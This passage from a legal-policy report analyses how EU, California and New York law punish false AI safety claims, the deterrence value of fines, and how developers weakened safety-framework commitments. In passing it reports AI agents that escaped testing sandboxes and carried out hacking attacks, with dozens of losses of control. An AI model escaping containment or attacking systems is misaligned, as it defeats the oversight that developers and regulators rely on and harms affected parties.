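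The law is less clear about misleading information that a developer volunteers. The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Article 101 mentions false information in the same clause as formal requests, so a developer could argue that a misleading remark in a dialogue is not covered. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission on their agents' attacks before making them public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If a company misled officials in such a briefing today, the Commission would do best to repeat its questions in a formal request. A misleading report of a serious incident is easier to punish, because the Act requires developers to report them.

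Under procedural rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the European Commission can check a developer's claims by demanding the same access to a model that the developer's employees have. It can also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. It can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information.

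### The Commission's first requests

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 26 August 2026) reports that more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia received the Commission's first requests for information in late August, covering safety, security and training. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and divides them into two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal dialogues. If Mondaq is right, the number of companies questioned about safety is unknown.

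The Commission did not name the recipients. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later confirmed an investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the AI Office had asked both companies about incidents involving their agents.

Some lawyers cited in that report argue that the AI Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act does apply if a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Act exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it does not expressly address escapes. A developer could therefore challenge a request for records about an unreleased model. It would have a much weaker defence if it answered the request falsely, because Article 101 penalises misleading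 information separately from other breaches.

The Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies on 11 October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that a request does not prove that a company broke the law. Checking the replies will take skilled staff. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the AI Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

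### What signing the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models. A model presumptively falls in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and the EU sets no minimum revenue. The Commission can therefore fine some developers that SB 53's penalties do not cover.

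Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Arab 48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory must write and implement a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy, though the public may see only a summary. The signatory must also review its compliance at least once a year and explain any departures to the AI Office.

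The Commission could find that a signatory broke the Act despite following the Code, because the Omnibus says such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity.

A developer cannot be punished merely for breaking a framework it filed under the Code, because Article 101 penalises breaches of the Act. Suppose a developer's framework promised an outside test for bioweapons risk, and the developer skipped it. The Commission would have to show that the developer had failed to evaluate the model adequately. It could use the framework as evidence of what the developer considered adequate, but the developer could reply that it had run a different test that was just as good. That defence would fail under SB 53, which penalises the broken promise. If the developer responded to a formal request from the Commission by saying that the outside test had taken place, the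 Commission could fine it for the false answer, however good the other test was.

The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Article 101 does not specify whether breaking a commitment should increase the fine or whether commitments should only be able to reduce it, when they are kept.

### Safety claims to consumers

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans businesses from misleading consumers. A claim breaks this rule if it is false or likely to deceive the average consumer, and is also likely to change that consumer's decision about a product. The directive expressly covers claims about a product's risks, the results of tests on it and the extent of the business's commitments. It also bans leaving out material information that consumers need.

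A developer can break the directive by making an honest mistake. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency's brochure said that certain hotels were available on certain dates only through the agency. The hotels had promised it exclusive rights, then let a competitor sell rooms too. The Court of Justice held that the brochure could be misleading even if the agency had taken proper care. National courts and authorities also do not have to prove that a developer never ran the tests it described. They can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is insufficient.

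In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a case under the country's consumer law against the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot could invent facts. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings.

The directive also treats breaking a commitment in a code of conduct as misleading if the trader agreed to be bound by the code and said so in its marketing. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, not aspirational, and the breach must be likely to affect a consumer's decision.

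It is unclear whether a developer's own safety framework counts as a code of conduct. The directive defines a code as rules for "traders who undertake to be bound", which suggests a document shared by several companies, but under the directive a single trader can also be responsible for a code. The EU's Code of Practice fits the definition better. Its signatories promise to carry out their frameworks, so a signatory that breaks its own framework probably breaks the Code too.

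Suppose a developer's French subscription page states, "We have signed the EU Code of Practice." The developer's framework promises an outside test of every new model, but the company releases one without the test. The special rule could apply because the page tells consumers that the company is bound by the Code, and the promise is firm and easy to check. The rule would not apply if the framework promised only to "aim for" outside testing. If the page also claimed that "outside experts test every model", an enforcer would not need the special rule, because that claim would be false.

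The enforcer would still have to show that the breach could affect a consumer's decision, which would be as hard for it as for the FTC when the breach concerns catastrophic risk. However, the Court of Justice interprets such decisions broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), it held that deciding to enter a shop counts, so deciding to start a free trial might too.

The directive bans some claims whether or not they affect anyone's decision. For example, a developer may not falsely claim that it has signed a code of conduct or that a public body has approved its model. The directive now also bans many environmental claims outright, but it has no such ban on generic safety claims such as "safe AI".

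National authorities enforce the directive, and consumers harmed by a breach can seek compensation. Approved consumer organisations can also sue on behalf of many people, which makes private enforcement easier than under California's Unfair Competition Law.

### Information for businesses that build on a model

The directive protects only consumers, so the hypothetical hospital software firm could not use it against the developer whose system card understated harmful answers. A separate 2006 directive prohibits advertising that misleads businesses. The AI Act also requires developers to give businesses that build on their models ("downstream providers") enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations.

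That right is limited. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents of the documentation, which include the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements and information about its training data, but not the results of safety tests. The hospital firm could complain if the documentation misstated the model's limitations, but it might not be entitled to know how often the model gives harmful medical answers.

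The firm could complain to the AI Office. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can lead the office to open an inquiry and send the developer formal questions. The Commission must also hear from the firm before closing any proceedings that the complaint started. But the firm would receive no compensation from a fine, so it would still have to sue under its contract or national law to recover its $6 million.

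### Safety claims and injuries

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets injured people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving carelessness. The directive expressly covers software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider how the maker presented the product.

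A developer's safety claims can therefore raise the standard that its product must meet. If it advertised a chatbot as suitable for teenagers in distress, and the chatbot encouraged one to harm himself, a court would judge the product partly against that advertisement. The developer could be liable even if it sincerely believed the claim, and the teenager would not have to prove that he relied on it. Warnings would give the developer only limited protection, since according to the directive's preamble, a maker cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

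The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover a business's financial losses, so the hospital firm could not recover the refunds it paid. An injured patient could sue the firm and, if the model itself was defective, the developer. The liability cap in the developer's contract with the firm would not limit the patient's claim. A court could order the developer to disclose its test records and, if the developer refused, presume that the model was defective.

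## Are the penalties large enough to deter?

The maximum penalties in the California and New York frontier AI laws are probably too small to deter a profitable lie. California's cap is $1 million per violation, which the largest developers earn in minutes. Older consumer protection laws allow much smaller penalties per violation, but the total can be far larger because a court may count thousands of violations. A lawsuit can also cost a company more than the fine.

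### The deterrence calculation

Economists usually assume that a fine deters a company if the expected fine exceeds the gain from breaking the law. The condition is *p* × *F* > *G*, where *p* is the chance that an enforcer catches the company and wins, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain.

Suppose a developer falsely states that outside experts have finished testing a model, launches it a month early as a result, and earns an extra $50 million. If the chance of liability is one in five, the fine must exceed $250 million to make the lie unprofitable. A $1 million fine has an expected cost of $200,000. Even if the developer were certain to pay that fine, it would still gain $49 million.

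A state could raise the chance of liability instead of the fine. If audits like those in Illinois raised that chance to four in five, the fine needed to deter would fall to $62.5 million, which is still far above the cap.

Small fines work better against carelessness than against deliberate lies. An honest developer must still decide how much to spend on checking its claims. To avoid an expected fine of $200,000, it would pay an engineer $5,000 to confirm that the experts tested the version on sale, but it would not pay $2 million for another round of tests.

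### How the caps fell

SB 53 had a maximum penalty of $10 million until legislators cut it to $1 million in September 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also removed the bill's penalty tiers, although the amount still depends on the severity of the violation.

New York cut its maximum penalties by the same proportion in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the cap for a first violation is now $1 million instead of $10 million, and the cap for later ones is $3 million instead of $30 million. Even the old $30 million penalty would not have deterred the developer in the example.

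New York's act does not specify when a violation counts as "subsequent". If the Attorney General proved ten false statements in one lawsuit, she could argue that the last nine were subsequent violations, which would make the maximum penalty $28 million. The developer would answer that the higher cap for subsequent violations applies only to companies that offend again after a court has penalised them, which would make the maximum $10 million.

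### What $1 million means to a frontier developer

Anthropic's registration statement for its November 2026 share offering made a frontier developer's detailed accounts public. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), and $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The annual figure comes from audited accounts, while quarterly figures are normally unaudited. On average, Anthropic took almost two hours to bring in $1 million in revenue in 2025, but less than eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

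OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. A source told Reuters that OpenAI expected its annualised revenue to reach $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At that rate, $1 million is about seven and a half minutes of revenue.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. But according to ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), the company held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of June. It could therefore easily pay any fine under the state frontier AI laws.

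In *New York's RAISE Act*, the lawyer John Eden calls a $1 million fine "a rounding error, not a deterrent" for the largest companies, but also fears that it could ruin a start-up. The risk to start-ups is small under the amended act, because its penalty for false statements applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

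These comparisons show that developers can afford the fine, but whether it deters them depends on what a particular lie is worth. Even a very rich company has no reason to risk $1 million for a gain of $100. But the value of a reassuring claim tends to grow with the business. A claim that raised sales by 0.1% would bring in $70 million a year for a company with $70 billion in annual revenue.

### How Johnson & Johnson's penalties reached $302 million

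California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) allows only $2,500 per violation, but in *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, a case about misleading claims for pelvic mesh implants, UCL penalties alone came to about $168 million after an appeal. That is about 168 times the SB 53 cap. The trial judge had found 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the state's False Advertising Law, and set the penalty for each at $1,250, half the maximum. *Cal. retains over $300 million in civil penalties against J&J on appeal* (Tushnet, 2022) puts the trial court's total at nearly $344 million.

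The judge reached such large numbers mainly by counting how often the company circulated misleading material. Instructions packed with thousands of devices could count as thousands of violations, even if every copy contained the same sentence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued on appeal that when advertising is a process, courts should count the consumers it targets instead of the communications. On that view, sending ten brochures to one doctor would be one violation.

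The appeals court removed about $42 million from the award, leaving $302 million under the two laws (Mealey's, *Panel strikes $42M from nearly $344M verdict against J&J*, 2022). The removed penalties were for sales visits, company-sponsored meals and health fairs. According to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), California had not proved that the company's oral marketing was likely to deceive doctors. An enforcer would have the same difficulty with an AI developer's unrecorded sales calls, but less with misleading emails, because copies of them remain.

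### Counting one false sentence in a framework

SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. Suppose a large developer's framework contains the false sentence "outside experts test every model before release." The framework stays online for 200 days, four system cards repeat the sentence, and the company emails it once to each of 3,000 business customers in California. The maximum penalty depends almost entirely on whether the court counts violations by the sentence, the day, the system card or the email.

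| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum under SB 53 | Maximum under the UCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence, once | 1 | $1 million | $2,500 |
| Each public document containing it | 5 | $5 million | $12,500 |
| Each day the framework is online | 200 | $200 million | $500,000 |
| Each customer who received it | 3,000 | $3 billion | $7.5 million |

Under SB 53, a court would probably count violations by document, because the ban applies when a developer makes a false statement, and publishing a new system card is a new act. Counting by day is less plausible because legislators usually say so when they want a daily penalty. New York's act, for example, allows $1,000 for each day that a large developer operates without filing its ownership statement. Counting by customer would produce a total that few judges would impose for a single false statement.

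Courts have counted UCL violations in several ways. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the misrepresentations, however many that person heard. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), the trial judge calculated penalties by the day for misleading price comparisons on a shopping website, and an appeals court upheld the total of about $6.8 million.

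Counting violations by customer would probably suit the emails best. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536* shows that the False Advertising Law allows another $2,500 per violation, so the 3,000 emails could bring penalties of up to $15 million under the two laws together. To reach the $250 million needed in the earlier example, the state would have to prove that 50,000 customers received the claim. That is realistic for a consumer chatbot's advertising, but not for a passage on bioweapons in a technical document. Many of the claims that SB 53 was written to cover would therefore carry the smallest UCL penalties, because few customers see them.

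The maximum penalty in California's suit against OpenAI is uncertain in the same way. If the judge counted 80 losses of control, the two named defendants together would face at most $400,000. If the judge instead counted 100,000 Californians who had received a misleading assurance about monitoring, the maximum would be $500 million.

A judge may impose less than the maximum penalty. According to LegalFix's *Section 17206*, a judge setting a penalty under the UCL considers factors such as the seriousness and persistence of the misconduct and the number of violations. The statute also lists the defendant's assets and net worth, so a judge may set a higher penalty for a richer company. The constitutional ban on excessive fines limits the total.

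### Costs beyond the fine

An injunction can cost a company more than a penalty. California is seeking a court order requiring OpenAI to implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If that work delayed a major model by a month, the lost sales could far exceed any SB 53 fine. Intentionally violating a UCL injunction can bring a further penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts separately, as Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) shows. A single breach lasting a year would add only up to about $2.2 million in penalties, although a judge could also hold the company in contempt.

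Courts do not always grant an injunction after finding deception. The judge in the Johnson & Johnson case refused one because the litigation had already made the public aware of the mesh's risks, according to the law firm Severson & Werson. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face attack similarly warned the public about OpenAI's testing, though California would answer that publicity does not fix a weak sandbox.

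Making a company give up its profits may not deter it if it will probably escape the penalty. If the developer in the first example had a one-in-five chance of surrendering its $50 million gain, and faced no other penalty, it would expect to lose only $10 million. To deter it, the state would still need to add a fine of more than $200 million. The state would also have to work out how much of the company's profit came from one misleading sentence, which would be hard if customers had many reasons to buy the model.

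Pre-trial discovery may worry a developer more than the penalty. Emails and test logs that a state obtains in one case can become public at trial and help other states, customers and investors bring their own claims. A judge can keep trade secrets confidential, but an email in which an executive admits that a safety claim is false would be hard to hide for long.

Lost business can also cost a developer far more than a fine. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned investors of possible material revenue losses after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models and the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk. Those actions did not follow a finding that Anthropic had made a false safety statement, so they indicate how costly losing a major customer's trust can be, but not how often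 a false claim would cause such a loss.

Developers listed on a stock exchange have more to lose. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of their first day of trading, so a fall of 0.1% would cost shareholders $1.3 billion. But a developer that misleads its customers bears only part of the loss if they blame the whole industry. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

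The people who approve a claim may also have different incentives from the company. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date could gain from a false claim while shareholders pay the fine. SB 53's penalty applies only to the developer. Florida, however, is suing under its older laws to hold Sam Altman personally liable and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land. Personal liability would deter executives less if OpenAI or an insurer paid on their behalf, though California law prevents insurers from covering UCL penalties that public prosecutors win.

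### Do low caps suit an uncertain science?

Supporters of low caps can argue that nobody yet knows how to measure catastrophic risk reliably, so large fines would punish companies for scientific disagreements. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called even $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error. The committee that analysed SB 53 quoted the *International AI Safety Report* on an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may prove unnecessary but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. A modest penalty is one compromise, because a state can gain experience with the rules before risking much damage.

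This argument is persuasive for contested estimates of risk, but the good-faith exception already protects estimates that are honest and reasonable. Scientific uncertainty does not excuse a developer for claiming to have run a test it never ran. A higher cap also would not require a higher fine for every mistake, because SB 53 ties the fine to the severity of the violation.

The industry's argument is stronger for breaches of a framework, which the good-faith exception does not cover. A developer that published an update two days late could in theory face the same maximum penalty as one that invented its test results. Legislators could solve this by keeping the $1 million cap for late documents and honest breaches and setting a much higher cap for knowing falsehoods.

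### Fines based on a company's size

A fine set as a percentage of turnover grows with the company, unlike a fixed cap. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of annual turnover for misleading the Commission, which would be $2.1 billion for a developer with $70 billion in turnover. If the chance of liability were one in five, the expected fine could reach $420 million, enough to deter a lie worth $50 million to the developer.

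However, the EU uses turnover from the previous financial year, which understates the size of a company growing as fast as Anthropic. On its 2025 revenue, 3% would be about $138 million. A one-in-five chance of paying that has an expected cost of less than $28 million, so the same lie would still be profitable.

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and up to 30% for repeat offences. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. These fines would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a false statement alone would not have triggered them.

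Turnover is also a crude measure of how much a company gains from a lie. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, so a percentage fine would cost it far more than a specialist AI company for the same false statement about a similar model. Basing the fine on revenue from the model concerned would be fairer, but a lie about an unreleased model would then incur no fine because the model has earned nothing. Regulators rarely impose the maximum. Facebook's $5 billion privacy settlement was about 9% of its previous year's revenue, but the company had allegedly broken an earlier FTC order.

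## Do developers make vaguer claims when false ones can be punished?

Penalties for false safety claims give developers a reason to check their claims, but also to make claims that nobody can check. Companies in other fields have responded in both ways. AI developers have weakened many of their safety commitments since SB 53 took effect, but they were doing so at about the same rate before, so the law is probably not the main cause.

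### Why a developer might choose vague words

Suppose a developer is choosing between "outside experts will test every model for 30 days" and "we use outside testing where appropriate". The precise promise is more profitable if *T* > *K* + *q* × *p* × *L*. *T* is the extra profit from customers' trust, *K* is the cost of keeping the promise, *q* is the chance that the company breaks it anyway, *p* is the chance that an enforcer then wins a case, and *L* is the cost of losing.

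If trust is worth $5 million, keeping the promise costs $3 million, and *q* and *p* are both one in five, a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of only $40,000, so the precise promise is still worth making. If losing also led to a court order that delayed a major model and cost the company $100 million, the expected cost would be about $4 million, and the vague sentence would be the better choice. The SB 53 penalty alone should therefore rarely make a large developer's claims vaguer, but the fear of injunctions and investor suits might.

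The expense of keeping a promise can influence a developer more than any penalty for breaking it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Overhead that large gives a company a reason to avoid a firm promise of monitoring even if nobody can sue it.

SB 53 gives developers more reason to hedge promises than statements of fact, because its good-faith exception covers statements but not failures to follow a framework. A cautious lawyer might approve "we ran 300 tests" but change "we will run 300 tests" to "we may run further tests".

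### When silence looks like bad news

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why companies might voluntarily reveal unflattering facts. Suppose four developers' models give harmful answers to 1, 2, 3 and 4 of every 100 dangerous requests. Each developer can publish its rate or stay silent, but cannot lie. If all four stay silent, buyers assume the average rate, 2.5, so the developers with rates of 1 and 2 gain by publishing. Buyers then assume that a silent developer's rate is about 3.5, so the developer with a rate of 3 publishes too. Only the developer with a rate of 4 stays silent, and buyers can infer its rate. Economists call this process unravelling.

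In this theory, a vague claim doesn't help a developer with a bad result. If a developer claims a rate of "fewer than 5 in 100", a sceptical buyer assumes that the rate is nearly 5 in 100, because a developer with a better result would have published it.

The argument assumes that developers can't get away with lying. If they could, the worst developer would also claim a rate of 1, and nobody would believe the number. Penalties for false claims can therefore encourage precise claims by making them credible.

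In practice unravelling often stops early because readers are not sceptical enough. In an experiment published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin let one player reveal or hide a number that another player had to guess. The first player earned more when the guess was high. Players tended to hide low numbers, and the guessers did not lower their guesses enough when a number was hidden. In a later experiment the same researchers required truthful reports but let players make them needlessly complicated. Players did so more than half the time, and earned more by doing it because the guessers made mistakes. Large frontier developers are in a similar position, since SB 53 requires them to publish a framework but leaves most of the wording to them.

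Silence is also harder to interpret when a company might have no result to report. If a system card gives no figure for bioweapons risk, the company may have run a test that went badly or may never have run one.

Vagueness can also last because every rival is vague. If all the leading developers write "we test extensively", customers have no figures to compare, and the first developer to publish a limit is the only one that critics can catch exceeding it. xAI had published a maximum rate of dishonest answers for its models, so The Midas Project could accuse it of releasing a model that exceeded that rate. For a developer to benefit from publishing a limit first, customers would have to reward precision enough to make up for that risk.

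### Canada's greenwashing law

Greenwashing means overstating environmental benefits, and greenhushing means keeping quiet about environmental goals to avoid criticism or liability. In June 2024 Canada amended its Competition Act to require companies to have evidence for environmental claims. For claims about a business as a whole, the evidence had to follow an "internationally recognized methodology", which the act did not define. The maximum penalty for a company was the greater of C$10 million and three times the benefit it gained from the claim, or 3% of worldwide revenue if nobody could reasonably calculate the benefit.

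As the amendments became law, the Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands companies, removed nearly everything from its website and social media accounts. It blamed uncertainty about how the authorities would interpret the new rules. The Competition Bureau was already investigating the group's advertising campaign about its members' plans to reach net zero emissions. The deletion shows that a company can respond very quickly to a new penalty, but it doesn't show whether the deleted claims were false. Either way, the public could no longer read the claims there, and critics lost a convenient record of what the companies had promised.

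In 2025, Royal Bank of Canada dropped a target of C$500 billion in sustainable finance, citing the amendments and a review of its own methods. The review had concluded that the bank might not have measured some of that finance appropriately, so the law probably helped remove a doubtful number. But the bank also withheld a ratio comparing its financing of low-carbon energy and fossil fuels, which some investors had wanted.

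In its November 2025 budget, Canada's government announced a partial repeal of its greenwashing rules, arguing that they had led some companies to slow or reverse environmental work. The repeal dropped the requirement for an internationally recognised methodology and cut back private parties' right to bring greenwashing cases, but companies still needed adequate evidence for their claims. The methodology requirement was the hardest part for an honest company to plan for because the methodology was undefined, so removing it while still requiring evidence was a reasonable response to greenhushing.

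Surveys suggest that greenhushing is common, but they do not establish that liability causes it. South Pole, a climate consultancy, surveyed more than 1,200 companies in 12 countries in 2022. Nearly a quarter did not plan to publicise their science-based climate targets beyond the minimum required. In its next survey, of about 1,400 companies, most respondents in nine of 14 sectors said they were deliberately communicating less about climate. The companies described their own behaviour, and South Pole sells climate advice to companies like these. The surveys also did not compare companies covered by a new greenwashing law with similar companies that were not, so they cannot separate fear of lawsuits from fear of political attacks or bad publicity.

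Canada's law did not require companies to publish climate plans, so they could avoid liability by saying nothing. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. If liability discourages them from making firm promises, they will probably publish frameworks that contain little.

### Privacy policies and investor suits

George Milne, Mary Culnan and Henry Greene compared the privacy notices of 312 websites in 2001 and 2003, during the FTC's early enforcement, and found that the notices had become longer and harder to read. Ryan Amos and colleagues later collected more than a million policies covering two decades and found that the typical policy had more than doubled in length. Websites also collected far more data over those decades, so policies may have grown simply because there was more to describe.

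The results were better when the law specified what a policy had to cover. Thomas Linden and colleagues compared 6,278 policies before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. The policies became considerably longer, but they also covered more practices and were more specific on average. Some policies covered more topics but described them less specifically. The regulation affected most large websites at once, so the study had no clearly unaffected group for comparison.

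In 2016, Joel Reidenberg and colleagues measured ambiguity in privacy policies by scoring vague terms such as "may" and "as necessary". Financial companies' privacy notices on a standard government form were less ambiguous than policies companies wrote freely. A standard form works well for a bank's data sharing because the possible answers are few and familiar. A form covering the risk that a model deceives its developer would be harder to design.

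Research on investor suits has produced conflicting results, but two studies suggest that suits reduce disclosure. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk studied 827 class actions over corporate disclosures and found that companies provided less information after investors sued them. Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang found that companies published more forecasts in US states that had made it harder for shareholders to sue on a company's behalf than in states that had not yet done so, which suggests that the threat of suits had discouraged forecasts.

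Joel Houston and colleagues examined other changes in the law and found instead that companies published fewer forecasts when lawsuits became less of a threat. A company may announce bad news early if it fears being sued for hiding it. The three state frontier AI laws create less of that pressure because none expressly bans omissions.

### How six developers rewrote their frameworks

The best evidence on AI developers comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traces 710 commitments across 12 revisions of published frameworks. It counts a commitment as weakened if, for example, the company narrowed its scope, raised a threshold or replaced "will" with "may".

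Six of the revisions replaced a framework from before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 with one from after it.

| Developer | Commitments in the old version | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
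| xAI | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 262 | 117 | 45 | 121 |

When these developers materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened, removed or moved it 72% of the time. The share was 78% among revisions completed before 2026, so SB 53 did not coincide with an increase. This comparison does not support the fear that legal duties make companies cautious, but it is rough because developers could see the law coming in 2025 and the EU's Code of Practice appeared in July of that year.

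Developers also added 121 commitments, so the new frameworks contain more promises than the old ones. Meta made 57 of the additions. Without Meta, weakened commitments outnumber those that companies strengthened or added, by 106 to 96. A count also gives every commitment equal weight, so a new promise to keep records offsets a deleted promise to pause.

A weaker claim is not always vaguer. The table below compares clauses that Zhu quotes as illustrations, not as a representative sample.

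| Developer and dates | Old clause | New clause | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 to February 2026 | "we will pause training" until the required security is in place | Delay only in specified competitive situations | Firm to conditional |
| Anthropic, same revision | Reassess after a fourfold rise in effective computing power or six months of improvements | Publish a risk report every three to six months | Different trigger, still precise |
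| Meta, February 2025 to April 2026 | "Do not release" a high-risk model | Deploy it if "sufficient mitigations" reduce the risk | Firm to a matter of judgment |
| Microsoft, February 2025 to February 2026 | Discuss improving the framework "every six months" | Do so "at least every twelve months" | Weaker, equally precise |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | Dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on the MASK test | A "systemic risk acceptance criteria" for each risk | Number to general standard |

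xAI's change best fits the theory of strategic vagueness. The company had already faced a public accusation of exceeding its dishonesty limit, and SB 53 then made breaching a framework punishable. Six months later the number was gone. But the timing doesn't prove the motive, since xAI could also have decided that MASK was a poor test.

Google DeepMind's wording became vaguer without the threat of punishment for false claims. In September 2025, a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the company published a new threshold for models that speed up AI research. The old version gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, while the new one referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

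OpenAI is missing from both tables because it had not replaced its 2025 Preparedness Framework when Zhu collected the documents. Its separate framework for SB 53, published in May 2026, is firm where the law or the EU Code sets a deadline but very loose where they leave OpenAI a choice. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months and to publish material changes within 30 days. But the section on outside experts has three sentences, and each uses "may" with its main verb.

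Developers also often fail to tell readers what they have changed. Zhu compared each revision with the company's own account of it. These accounts, available for eight revisions, omitted 30% of material changes and mentioned only the general subject of another 34%, without making clear what had changed or in which direction. Companies did not clearly identify 70% of the commitments they weakened, compared with 52% of those they strengthened.

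Zhu found no explanation from xAI for any of the revisions to its framework, including the June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification when it materially modifies its framework. If xAI didn't publish one, it may have violated SB 53, whatever its reasons for the changes.

These figures have a serious weakness. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first coding and performed the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the commitments independently. The checks changed 125 judgments about whether a company had announced a change, 84 of them from "not announced" to "partly announced", but barely affected the finding that most changes weakened a commitment.

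### Anthropic's February 2026 policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, was built on if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these as protocols that trigger specific responses when a model reaches a predefined capability threshold. In the most demanding one, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to make them safe. In the May 2025 version, the company still promised to pause training if a model became too capable for its security.

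Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unilateral promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good.

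Neither promise applies when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when a race is most dangerous. Both would also be hard to enforce, because "clear evidence", "strong argument" and "significant lead" all depend on Anthropic's judgment. An enforcer would have to show that the company did not believe what it claimed to believe.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include safeguards against biological misuse at least as strong as its existing ones. Its recommendations for the industry are more ambitious, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress.

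Some of the new promises are firmer than the old ones. In an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to "solicit input from external experts in relevant domains". The new version requires public comments from an independent reviewer if a risk report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether the model is highly capable, but it uses a fairly concrete test, which is whether the model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic says that in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

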